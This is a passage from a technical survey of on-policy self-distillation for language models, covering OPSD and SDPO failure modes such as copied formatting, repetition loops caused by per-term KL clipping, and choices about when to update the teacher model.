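Such a mask also misses references in the middle of a response. *Self-Distilled RLVR* gives an example from a student trained with OPSD on a question about sample means. The student assumes that there are nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". Later it writes that its calculation contradicts the reference solution, and starts to recheck its work. Its prompt contains no reference solution, so the student is treating invented information as evidence, which is a worse problem than odd wording.

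Narrowing the training target did not stop the student from referring to a solution it had not seen. *Self-Distilled RLVR* tested OPSD with the full vocabulary, with only the teacher's most likely token at each position, and with only the student's most likely token. These references became more frequent over 100 steps in all three versions. The problem was worst with the teacher's top token and mildest with the student's.

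### A formatting habit that took over

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how far a copied format can spread. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics, science questions, tool use and coding in sequence, with 50 steps for each of the first three stages and 20 for coding. They compared GRPO with three versions of SDPO. Two left the reasoning out of the loss and distilled only the answer, one with a frozen teacher and the other with an EMA teacher (α = 0.05). The third used a frozen teacher and distilled both the reasoning and the answer. The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks after each stage; before training, it was 61.6%.

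| Method | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher, reasoning distilled | 61.0 | 58.8 | 52.5 | 42.8 |
| SDPO, EMA teacher | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With a frozen teacher, SDPO kept up with GRPO for two stages and scored much higher on science, the task it had just learned (65.7% against 56.4%). Then the tool-use stage lowered its tool-use score from 48.5% to 37.4%, and the coding stage lowered it further to 9.9%. The same tool-use training had raised the untrained model's score from 48.9% to 55.5%, so the harm depended on the model's earlier training in mathematics and science.

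With the EMA teacher, the model's accuracy and its ability to produce well-formed output both collapsed. It endlessly repeated `\boxed`, the typesetting command that puts a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts ask for a boxed answer, but the tool-use prompts ask for the name of a tool and its inputs. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop between the student and the teacher. The student writes the command, the teacher, whose weights now partly come from the student, gives it a high probability, and the next update makes the student more likely to write it again. The divergence between the two copies fell sharply during this stage because both gave the same wrong output a high probability.

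The teacher's prompt may have contributed. The template printed in the paper includes an instruction to put the final answer in `\boxed`, followed by a correct solution. If Wang and colleagues used it unchanged for tool use, they explicitly instructed the teacher to produce the format that took over. Anyone training on several tasks should check that the teacher's template specifies the same answer format as the student's.

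Changing the task order avoided total collapse but didn't prevent serious damage. When tool use came second and science third, the model ended at 72.6% on science but 13.6% on tool use.

Random masks didn't prevent it either. Leaving a random 25% of tokens out of the loss gave an average of 1.9% after the third stage, and leaving out 75% gave 23.5%, with tool use at zero in both cases. A random mask removes useful tokens and repeated commands in the same proportion, so it can weaken the loop but can't change which wording the teacher favors.

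### Drift in weights and responses

Wang and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the models. They compared each weight matrix before and after training by its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They also measured how far the main directions had rotated and whether the most important entries were still the same. GRPO changed all of these least, followed by SDPO with a frozen teacher, then SDPO with an EMA teacher, and distilling the reasoning changed them most. SDPO also moved the model's AIME responses further from its original ones, as measured by an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers.

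The size of the drift is a poor guide to whether a destructive habit has formed. The version that distilled the reasoning drifted furthest but still averaged 42.8% at the end, while the EMA version drifted less and fell to zero.

The comparison with GRPO is not entirely fair, because SDPO's learning rate was ten times higher, which alone would move the weights further. The untrained model also scored only 32.7% on AIME, although Kaur and colleagues measured 72.0% for the same model on three competitions with a much higher token limit. Training responses here were limited to 14,336 tokens, and if the tests had a similar limit, some of SDPO's early gain on AIME came from finishing sooner. Neither the learning rate nor the token limit explains the repeated command or the loss of tool use.

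The damage also varied by model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fell from 51.6% to 11.6% over three stages of SDPO with a frozen teacher, but rose to 71.8% with GRPO. Olmo-3-7B-Think barely changed over four SDPO stages, from 46.0% to 45.6%, but reached 59.9% with GRPO. These results conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that self-distillation lets a model learn several skills in turn without forgetting, though the disagreement depends heavily on how the finished model is tested.

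### Why better answers need not mean new wording

A theorem in *Denser ≠ Better* separates the change needed for better answers from the change in wording. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and a tenth of its correct responses begin with "Based on the text". A developer wants 80% correct answers with as little change to the model as possible, measured by the KL divergence of the new model from the old. The solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, here 1.6, and shrinks every wrong one equally. The mix of openings among correct responses stays the same. A teacher with a passage in its prompt might reach the same accuracy with a very different mix:

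| Model | Correct, plain opening | Correct, "Based on the text" | Wrong | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| Smallest change | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Teacher's wording | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.85 |

By the theorem, the extra 0.65 is exactly the divergence between the last two rows. This divergence is a sum over tokens, so every position where the teacher gives one acceptable wording a higher probability than another adds to it.

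But the theorem compares SDPO's target with an ideal, not with GRPO. Nothing guarantees that GRPO finds the smallest change, and these runs didn't include a KL penalty to encourage it. The theorem explains how distillation can change a model unnecessarily, but the evidence that GRPO changes it less comes from the measurements.

### Leaving out the reasoning

The two SDPO versions that distilled only the final answer already used a large mask. Wang and colleagues tested the mask's effect by training on one task at a time with a frozen teacher. The table compares accuracy on AIME and on BFCLv4, a test of tool calls. The untrained model scored 32.7% on AIME and 76.3% on BFCLv4.

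| Training task | AIME, answer only | AIME, reasoning too | BFCLv4, answer only | BFCLv4, reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.4 | 38.1 | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| Science | 55.6 | 42.1 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Tool use | 47.7 | 53.3 | 76.0 | 80.6 |

They conclude that distilling reasoning helps when the reasoning is short and follows a fixed structure, as in tool use, and hurts when it is long and full of false starts. In mathematics, many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, so the teacher's preference at a given step may be only a matter of style.

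In the same paper, however, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO did better when the reasoning was distilled. After mathematics training, it scored 54.6% on AIME with the reasoning distilled and 51.3% with it masked, and 43.8% and 38.5% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Masking the reasoning is therefore worth testing on a long-reasoning model but isn't a safe default. It also still trains the student on the teacher's formatting in the final answer, which is where the repeated `\boxed` came from.

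### Weighting by the teacher's entropy

Several schemes try to pick out unreliable tokens from the probabilities alone. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the teacher's entropy at each position:

1. If the entropy is below a threshold, the loss is reverse KL.
2. If it is above the threshold, the loss also includes forward KL.

The idea is that reverse KL works well where the teacher puts most of its probability on one continuation, while forward KL preserves the alternatives where the teacher spreads its probability over several. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) supports the claim about forward KL. With every teacher tested, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, both on the student's own text and on text from elsewhere. Computing the teacher's entropy needs no extra forward pass, but it does need the teacher's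 whole distribution, not just the probability of the token the student wrote.

With a self-teacher, the rule can miss positions where the privileged context has removed doubt. In the running example, the student gives "Wait" 0.20, "Therefore" 0.30 and everything else 0.50, an entropy of 1.03. The teacher gives them 0.04, 0.60 and 0.36, an entropy of 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, the teacher counts as confident here, so the loss is reverse KL alone. Adding forward KL wouldn't keep the student's probability of "Wait" at 0.20, because the target would still be 0.04. The rule can also miss copied phrases, since the teacher may be very confident of a phrase that appears in its prompt.

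Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, tried the entropy rule on Qwen3-4B with a self-teacher that saw the solution. The rule averaged 69.1% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 70.3% for ordinary OPSD. They attribute the lower score to the entropy signal, but the two methods also use different divergences. OPSD uses forward KL everywhere, and Zhao and colleagues had already found that it works better with forward KL than with reverse KL.

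### Disagreement and direction

Another possible signal is the disagreement between teacher and student. Measuring it requires only the two sets of probabilities that distillation already uses. *DemoPSD* (2026), short for disagreement-modulated policy self-distillation, uses this signal. Like SDPO, it puts a correct rollout from the group in the teacher's prompt, but it skips distillation for any question without one.

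It is hard to know in advance whether to give large gaps more or less weight. More weight strengthens the push against "Wait" in the running example, which hurts if the doubt was justified. Less weight protects "Wait" but also weakens the teacher's correction of a confident mistake. Armandpour and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between divergence and the usefulness of the signal, which suggests that neither choice is reliable.

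*DemoPSD* may also share SDPO's problem of circular feedback. If the teacher's prompt contains the rollout it is scoring, the teacher can predict nearly every token by copying. The gap between teacher and student then mostly reflects how unlikely each token was under the student, and is a poor measure of whether the token was a good step.

Token routing goes further by giving different tokens different kinds of update. The entropy rule is a mild example because it chooses between two losses. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) argues that earlier methods with privileged teachers adjust only the strength of the teacher's influence or the tokens where it applies. Its method also uses entropy to choose the direction of the update, so it can move the student towards the teacher at some tokens and away from it at others. AntiSD, described earlier, moves the student away at every token. Choosing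 the direction token by token is more flexible, but a mistake does more harm because it trains the student to do the opposite of a good correction, whereas a badly chosen weight only weakens that correction.

### Weighting by position

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a weight that depends only on how far through the response a token comes. They based it on a test of the teacher's suggestions:

1. The student writes a response that reaches the right answer.
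2. The same model, now with the answer in its prompt, scores that response. The researchers pick positions where it sees several plausible next tokens.
3. They force each of the teacher's preferred alternatives into the response at that position.
4. The student continues from there without the answer. If its continuations usually fail, the researchers label the position unreliable.

Continuing with the student's prompt is essential, because a model that can see the answer could recover from almost any bad token.

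Only eight of 279 positions in 61 problems were unreliable, and these tended to come early. After adjusting for differences between problems, an unreliable position came earlier than a reliable one about 83% of the time (95% interval 66 to 95%). The teacher's entropy and three other measures of its uncertainty were little better than chance at distinguishing unreliable positions from reliable ones.

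The resulting weight for token t in a response of L tokens is

w = 0.25 + 0.75 · sigmoid( (r − 0.30) / 0.10 ), where r = (t − 0.5) / L

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is about 0.29 at the start, 0.63 at 30% of the way through and 0.91 at the midpoint. The method multiplies each token's loss by its weight and averages within each response before averaging over the batch, so long responses don't dominate. It adds almost nothing to the cost. These are the results on Qwen3-4B:

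| Benchmark | OPSD | Entropy rule | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.33 | 95.33 | 95.34 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.19 | 73.61 | 76.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 65.65 | 67.78 |
| HMMT 2025 | 43.89 | 41.94 | 43.33 |
| Average | 70.27 | 69.13 | 70.66 |

An average gain of 0.39 points is very small, and the gains on two other models were 0.35 and 0.50. Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, which measures variation in the test responses but not between training runs. A milder version of the schedule scored 73.98% on AIME 2024, below ordinary OPSD, so the gain on that benchmark depends on the settings.

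The result of the test behind the weight also has a simpler explanation. Late in a correct response, most of the work is done, so the student can reach the answer after almost any forced token, while early on it has more left to get wrong. To show that the teacher's early suggestions are especially bad, the test would need to compare continuations from them with fresh continuations from the student's own token at the same positions.

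*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends the opposite, giving early tokens more weight, when the teacher is a separate, stronger model. As the student's response moves away from anything the teacher would write, the teacher's feedback on later tokens becomes less useful. Both findings can be true because the two kinds of teacher have different weaknesses. A developer who switches from an external teacher to a self-teacher should test the position weights before reusing them.

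### Letting the reward set the direction

*Self-Distilled RLVR* limits the teacher's role more strictly. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the family that includes GRPO.) As in the checked runs described earlier, whether the answer is judged correct sets the direction of every update, and the teacher sets only its size. For a response with GRPO advantage A, the steps are as follows.

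1. Divide the teacher's probability of the token by the student's. If the response was wrong, turn the ratio upside down.
2. Limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Mix it with 1, using a share λ that starts at one half and falls to zero over the first 50 steps.
4. Multiply A by the result.

In the earlier group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. With λ at one half, the two words from the running example get these values:

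| Token | Teacher ÷ student | In a correct response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 | +1.56 | −0.64 |
| Therefore | 2.0 | +1.91 | −0.52 |

The teacher still disfavors expressions of doubt, but it can no longer turn a reward for "Wait" in a correct response into a penalty. The method also updates only tokens the student wrote, so the teacher can't introduce a new phrase like "the reference solution". But if the student uses such a phrase in a correct response, the update reinforces it, and more strongly where the teacher favors it.

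On the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, this method averaged 56.2% over five benchmarks, up from 51.5% before this training. OPSD scored 52.5%, SDPO 52.7% and GRPO 53.9%. Adding OPSD's loss directly to GRPO's gave 52.9%, worse than GRPO alone. The method needs one extra forward pass per response, which takes little time compared with generating the response. Its teacher needs only the final answer.

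The gain over GRPO is surprisingly large given that the printed algorithm lets the teacher change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and not at all from step 50 of 200 onwards. The paper's final formula omits the fading share, and its 20% limit applies only to increases in reward in correct responses and reductions in penalty in wrong ones. Under that formula, "Wait" would keep only a fifth of its reward in a correct response and get five times the penalty in a wrong one, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check which version the code uses. The results table gives one score per method and covers one model, so it can't show how much of the 2.3-point lead would remain if the experiment were repeated.

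Using the reward this way also gives up one of self-distillation's main benefits, a learning signal when every response in a group is wrong. The advantages are then zero, as in GRPO, and the teacher's ratio can't change that. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this by keeping a full distillation loss alongside the reward, but this can let the teacher's wording back into the student. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (October 2026) keeps the reward's direction and replaces the ordinary teacher signal with a "lookahead" one.

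### One response, three masks

An invented response shows what these schemes miss. A student that has begun to copy its teacher is asked "What is 15% of 80?" Its prompt contains no example or solution, but it answers, "Based on the example, 15% of 80 is 8. Wait, that is 10%, so the answer is 12. This matches the given solution."

The table shows how much each part counts in the loss under three schemes. The first masks the first four words. The second masks any word or phrase from a list containing "based on the example", "reference solution" and "wait". The third uses the position weights above, counting each word as one token and averaging within each part.

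| Part of the response | First four words masked | Word list | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the example, | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 15% of 80 is 8. | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Wait, | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| that is 10%, so the answer is 12. | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| This matches the given solution. | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first-token mask removes only the copied opening. The word list also removes the opening but leaves "the given solution", because the list has "reference solution". The position weight reduces the opening's influence by about two thirds but gives its highest weight to "the given solution". A reward-based rule would remove neither phrase, because the final answer is correct and the rule would reinforce every part of the response.

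"Wait" is the most useful word here because it leads to the correction. The list turns off the loss at that word, so the teacher can neither discourage nor encourage it there. If the developer instead used the list to penalize matches or delete them from the training text, the student would learn to go straight from 8 to a wrong answer. Longer lists still miss some paraphrases. Kim and colleagues' list of ten markers covered most common expressions of doubt but missed "I think".

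With a full-vocabulary loss, masking the positions where the student wrote "wait" doesn't protect the word at positions where the student could have written it but wrote something else. In the first worked example of a gradient, the student gave "so", "wait" and "then" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the teacher gave them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. If the student wrote "so", the mask doesn't cover that position, and the update still lowers the probability of "wait".

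A developer could close this gap by editing the target instead of the list of positions. At every position, the code would set the teacher's probability for each listed token equal to the student's and rescale the rest. In the example, the target becomes 0.54 for "so", 0.30 for "wait" and 0.16 for "then". The forward-KL gradient on "wait" is then zero, whichever word the student wrote. The same edit would stop the teacher from raising the student's probability of starting a response with "Based". This method is untested. It would protect pointless uses of "wait" as well as useful ones, and updates to other tokens could still change the word's probability through shared weights.

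## Checking what a cap on the loss does

OPSD also limits the influence of style by capping how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the forward KL at a position, usually at 0.05. Zhao and colleagues added the cap because the teacher and student differ much more on stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, and they found that the cap stabilized training. But Huang, Li and colleagues proved in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) that the cap can push the student away from the teacher. In their training runs, models trained with the cap wrote more and more responses that repeated the same few tokens until they hit the length limit.

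### The evidence for the cap

The capped loss limits each term T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ) of the forward KL to at most 0.05. A term is positive when the student gives the token less probability than the teacher does, and negative when it gives more, so the cap affects only tokens whose probability the student underestimates.

The cap mostly affects tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability, whether they are stylistic or mathematical. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6, the cap applies once the student's probability falls below 0.55. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the cap applies only when the student's probability is below 0.00007.

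Zhao and colleagues tested the cap by training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 for about 100 steps and measuring its accuracy on AIME 2024. Accuracy held up with the cap but deteriorated without it. In their main results, the capped model rose from 51.5% to 57.2%. They conclude in their blog post that the cap "stabilizes training and prevents performance collapse", but they also warn that accuracy can collapse if training continues past 100 steps. They did not tune the cap's value of 0.05. Their comparison of forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence used capped versions of all three.

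Many later studies copied the cap. Those listed by Huang and colleagues include two described earlier, the study that weights tokens by position and the one that shows the teacher a solution to a different problem.

### Why a capped token becomes less likely

A capped term is constant, so it has no gradient. The student's probabilities must add up to one, however, so the remaining terms still act on every logit, and training can still change the capped token's probability.

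1. The logarithm of the student's probability for a token is its logit minus a quantity that depends on all the logits.
2. The derivative of token w's term with respect to token v's logit is therefore T(w) · S(v), with T(v) subtracted if w and v are the same token.
3. Only uncapped terms contribute to the total. If U is the teacher's total probability on the uncapped tokens, the gradient is U · S(v) − T(v) for an uncapped token and U · S(v) for a capped one.
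4. U · S(v) is always positive. The softmax function never gives a token zero probability, and U can't be zero, because the student can't underrate every token at once.

Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of every capped token, although the student already gives each of these tokens too little probability. Without the cap, U is 1 and the gradient is S(v) − T(v), which is negative for these tokens, so gradient descent would raise their logits.

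The cap can also make the loss raise an uncapped token's logit when the exact loss would lower it. This happens when the student's probability for the token v is between T(v) and T(v) / U.

Suppose the student has just repeated a phrase. It can copy the phrase's next token again, end the repetition with the teacher's most probable token, or write something else. The gradients below use invented probabilities and a cap of 0.05.

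| Next token | Teacher | Student | Exact term | Capped term | Exact gradient | Capped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.416 | +0.050 | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| Copy | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.182 | −0.182 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.041 | −0.041 | +0.05 | −0.04 |

The cap reverses all three signs. Under the exact loss, one step of size 1 on the logits lowers the probability of copying from 0.55 to 0.44 and raises the probability of exiting to 0.41. Under the capped loss, the same step raises the probability of copying to 0.59 and lowers the probability of exiting to 0.26.

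### Where the capped loss is lowest

A token's probability can rise even as its logit falls, because the other logits move too. If the student in the example gave "Exit" 0.05, "Copy" 0.85 and "Other" 0.10, the capped loss would lower the logit of "Copy" faster than that of "Exit", so the probability of "Exit" would rise slightly. Huang and colleagues therefore also worked out which student distribution minimizes the capped loss when the set of capped tokens stays fixed. In that distribution, the capped tokens get zero probability, and each uncapped token gets T(v) / U, which is more than the teacher gives it.

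In the example, that means 0 for "Exit", 0.75 for "Copy" and 0.25 for "Other". The capped loss is −0.32 at those values, −0.17 for the current student and 0 for a student that matches the teacher perfectly, so correcting the current student would raise the loss.

The cap has no effect once the student is close to the teacher. In the example, it no longer applies when the student's probability of exiting reaches 0.55, and from there the two losses have the same gradient. *PAST* (2026) makes the same point about the region around a perfect match. Far from a match, the cap can reverse the correction the student needs, and the paper gives a two-token example in which the true KL is 5.892 and the capped sum is −0.180.

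This also makes the training loss misleading, because it can fall while the student moves away from the teacher. The documentation for Zhao and colleagues' code warns that the capped loss can be negative. *OPSRD* (2026) keeps caps of 0.05 and 0.06 but logs the uncapped divergence separately for this reason.

### Four pairs of training runs

The proof concerns one position with a fixed set of capped tokens. In training, that set keeps changing and all positions share the same weights, so Huang and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B models for 200 updates, with 30 problems per update and one response to each. The teacher was a frozen copy that saw the reference solution. The models in each pair differed only in the cap. Across pairs, thinking mode varied for the student and the teacher. The pair with thinking off for both also had a shorter response limit (8,192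 tokens instead of 18,432).

They measured repetition by finding stretches of text in which every token matches the one a fixed distance before it. A terminal loop is a stretch of this kind that runs to the end of the response, is at least 30 tokens long and contains at least three full repeats. A program can find these loops by trying each distance from 2 to 50 tokens and checking for matches backwards from the last token. The table gives the number of terminal loops in the 25 updates when they first became common and in the last 25 updates. Each figure is out of 750 responses.

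| Thinking mode (student / teacher) | Loops become common | Capped, at onset | Uncapped, same updates | Capped, last 25 | Uncapped, last 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off / on | 51–75 | 307 | 0 | 381 | 1 |
| on / off | 76–100 | 206 | 0 | 26 | 1 |
| off / off | 151–175 | 109 | 1 | 155 | 2 |
| on / on | 101–125 | 30 | 1 | 35 | 0 |

Over all of training, each capped run produced 25 to 450 times as many terminal loops as the matching uncapped run. OPSD's usual combination of modes, in the first row, did worst, and by the end half of its training responses ended in a loop.

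The loops differed between pairs. With thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, the student mostly repeated an arrow symbol where the teacher gave a higher probability to a command for ordinary text. With thinking off for both, most loops repeated formatting at the end of an answer, such as nested `\boxed` commands. `\boxed` also came to dominate the output in Wang and colleagues' runs, although they attributed that failure to an EMA teacher.

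### How a repetition turns into a loop

The capped models did not always start more repetitions than the uncapped ones. In the last 25 updates, the first pair's capped model started 2,814 and its uncapped model started 3,154. But 26.6% of the capped model's repetitions grew to at least 30 tokens and three repeats, compared with 0.2% of the uncapped model's.

Huang and colleagues looked for the cause at the point where a phrase occurs for the second time. They added up the probability each model gave to all tokens that would break the repetition. Early in training, the student's total was 79 to 104% of the teacher's. It stayed close to the teacher's in the uncapped runs but fell to 41 to 70% of it in the capped ones. By then, 71 to 84% of the teacher's probability of breaking the repetition was on capped tokens, whose logits the loss pushes down.

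After loops became common, the capped students gave the copied token more probability than the teacher did at 32 to 77% of positions in the next few repeats, compared with 4 to 6% in the uncapped runs. At the same positions, the exact loss would on average have lowered that token's logit, while the capped loss slightly raised it.

Those early repeats may be the last point at which the teacher can correct the student. *Mismatch Matters* (2026), which studies ordinary on-policy distillation, took responses in which a student had started to loop and cut them off 200 tokens into the repetition. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, then continued each response with greedy decoding, and it kept repeating the loop in 93% of cases. When the teacher also assigns high probability to the repetition, it gives no useful correction under any loss.

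### Stability over a short run

The capped models looked better at first. This table gives average accuracy on AIME 2025 in percent and the share of test responses that ended in a loop after 200 updates. The untrained model scored 64.5% and looped in 0.6% of responses.

| Thinking mode (student / teacher) | Capped, update 25 | Uncapped, update 25 | Capped, update 200 | Uncapped, update 200 | Capped, loops | Uncapped, loops |
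|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off / on | 66.1 | 62.2 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| on / off | 59.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 1.7 |
| off / off | 66.4 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| on / on | 63.6 | 58.1 | 45.8 | 51.7 | 30.3 | 1.1 |

At update 25, the capped model was ahead in every pair, and on AIME 2024 as well. By update 200, it was behind in three of the four pairs, and the gaps were larger on AIME 2024, at 13, 4 and 19 points. In the other pair, both models failed. The uncapped model stopped closing its thinking block, so the grader found no answer. The capped model failed more slowly, so it would have looked stable in a short test.

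Zhao and colleagues' result and the later failures are therefore compatible. Their ablation covered about 100 steps and measured accuracy, not repetition. They also trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and cut rollouts off at 1,024 tokens, while Huang and colleagues trained all the weights on much longer responses. Either difference could delay the loops, so 51 to 75 updates is not a reliable estimate of when they would appear in Zhao and colleagues' setup.

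*DualOPSD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when the original setup runs for longer. Its OPSD runs used LoRA, 1,024-token rollouts and a cap on the loss, with thinking off for both copies of the model. Extending training from 100 steps to about 250 doubled the share of test responses that hit the token limit, from 6.5% to 13.1%, and reduced the average gain over the untrained model from 4.6 points to 2.9. The paper has no uncapped run for comparison, so the cap may not be the cause.

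### Limits of the evidence

Huang and colleagues trained each of their eight setups only once. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in loop counts, which is large and consistent, but it could more easily explain the smaller differences in accuracy. To save bandwidth, they also computed the loss over only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens. The proof holds for any vocabulary, and both runs in each pair used the same approximation, but the loop counts might differ with the full vocabulary.

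All four models trained without the cap finished with lower scores on AIME 2025 than the untrained model. Two of them dropped by 7 and 13 points without looping much, so their drops need an explanation other than looping, such as the effect of the solution in the teacher's prompt.

The capped models didn't lose the ability to solve problems either. After 200 updates, their pass@12, the share of problems solved at least once in twelve attempts, was no lower than their twins' on either competition. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of reliability rather than ability. Many of the looping responses would probably have been wrong anyway, since the first capped model looped 18 points more often than its twin on AIME 2025 but scored less than 3 points lower.

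Loops also have causes unrelated to the cap. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some endless responses to the teacher and student using different tokens to end the text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reduced repetition by leaving truncated responses out of the loss.

The clearest evidence for the cap comes from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *Learning from the Self-future* (2026), which uses reverse KL, a cap of 0.05 raised the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.0% to 81.0%. Without the cap, accuracy began to collapse around step 150 and ended at 69.4%. These models write into a fixed number of positions, 256 in training, so they may have less opportunity to loop endlessly.

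### Smaller caps and other symptoms

Lowering the cap doesn't make it safer, because the gradient on a capped token, U · S(v), doesn't depend on the cap's value. A lower cap only applies to more tokens. With a cap close to zero, almost any noticeable mismatch gives a lower loss than a perfect match.

Some OPSD runs use caps this low. With thinking off for both copies, Zhao and colleagues' code sets the cap to one millionth for the two smaller Qwen3 models and one ten-millionth for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chen, Guo and colleagues used the same values. In their Qwen3-4B runs, the full forward KL between teacher and student rose from 0.19 at step 20 to 2.04 at step 100, averaged over three runs. They attribute the rise to a frozen teacher that can't adapt to the student, but a loss that pushes the student away from the teacher would also raise the KL.

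The student nevertheless improved, from 17.6% to 22.5% over three competitions, and its responses grew by about 4,100 tokens. This resembles AntiSD, which deliberately moves the student away from a teacher that has seen the solution. The tiny cap may have done something similar by accident. An uncapped run with the same settings would test this.

In another experiment, they applied the cap to a second loss, which trains the teacher to follow the student. Averaged over three model sizes, the cap reduced the student's final accuracy from 29.6% to 17.8%. It also gave the shortest responses at every size, so this kind of cap doesn't always lead to longer responses.

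The cap might also contribute to what *E²-OPSD* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls entropy overshoot, a failure in which the student becomes less certain than its teacher and stays that way. The paper attributes this partly to forward KL. Suppose the teacher gives one token 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, and the cap applies to the first. The capped loss is then lowest when the student spreads its probability evenly over the other ten, which gives it an entropy of 2.30, compared with the teacher's 0.56.

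### Limiting the signal without reversing it

A safer way to limit a position's influence is to multiply its whole loss by a weight. The code computes the exact KL at each position. If the KL is above a chosen limit, the weight is the limit divided by the KL; otherwise the weight is 1. The code must treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the loss at every position above the limit would equal the limit and have no gradient. In the earlier example, the KL is 0.19, so a limit of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.26.

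| Loss | Exit | Copy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forward KL | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Forward KL, each term capped | +0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Forward KL, whole position scaled | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Exact reverse KL | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Reverse KL, each term capped | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Scaling whole positions makes the correction about a quarter as strong but keeps its direction. It also suits the original problem, because Zhao and colleagues measured the imbalance between style and mathematics by averaging over positions. The last row shows that switching to reverse KL does not help if the cap on each term remains. Liu, Fang and colleagues scale whole positions according to how much the student's entropy differs from the teacher's. However, they keep the cap on each term inside the scaled loss, so the signs can still be wrong.

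A developer can also limit the target instead of the loss, as *Purified OPSD* does with a smooth cap on the log-ratio. Caps of 5, 10 and 20 all did better than standard OPSD. If distillation scores only the token the student wrote, a developer can limit the score itself. Limiting a score of −20 to −5 keeps it negative, so the update still moves in the same direction. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* recommends hard limits of this kind, or compressing the signal on a log scale.

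A developer who already uses a cap can check it on saved rollouts, without training, by computing the exact and capped gradients at each position and their cosine similarity. In the example the similarity is −0.98, so the capped update points almost exactly opposite to the exact one. If negative values are common where phrases start to repeat, the next step is to train a matched pair of models, one with the cap and one without. Both runs should last at least 200 updates and allow responses long enough for loops to form.

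## Deciding when the teacher's weights may change

A toy calculation shows why the teacher's update schedule matters even when the loss is exact and has no cap. Suppose a student writes "Wait" with probability 0.20 at a certain kind of step, and having a solution in the prompt halves the probability a model gives that word. A frozen teacher with the solution in its prompt gives "Wait" 0.10. The student drops to 0.10 and stops changing because it now matches the teacher. If the developer then copies the student into the teacher, the solution halves the new teacher's probability from 0.10 to 0.05. The student drops to 0.05 as well, and further copies take it to 0.025, 0.0125 and so on.

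The calculation assumes that the solution always halves the probability. In a real model, the effect might weaken as the word gets rarer. But the loss wouldn't stop the decline, because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

Most schedules change the teacher's weights whether or not the student has caught up with the teacher. To compare them, suppose that the student closes a tenth of the remaining gap in log-probability at every step, and that averaging two sets of weights averages their log-probabilities (only roughly true in a real network). The probability of "Wait" then changes as follows.

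| Teacher | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Trust region, 1% current weights | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| EMA, α = 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.017 |
| Hard refresh every 50 steps | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Hard refresh every step | 0.0002 | almost 0 |

The initial teacher always makes up 99% of the trust-region teacher's blend, but its share of an EMA teacher has no lower limit, however small α is. The hard refresh every 50 steps and the EMA with α = 0.04 have almost the same average lag, about 24 steps, but changes compound faster under the EMA because it starts adding the student's changes to the teacher immediately. Under the hard refresh, the student catches up with the teacher and then has no new target until the next copy.

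### Evidence for and against a moving teacher

Kim and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with an EMA teacher (α = 0.05) while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics. The EMA teacher shortened responses more and reduced accuracy more. They attribute this to a feedback loop like the one in the toy calculation, in which a more confident student produces a more confident teacher.

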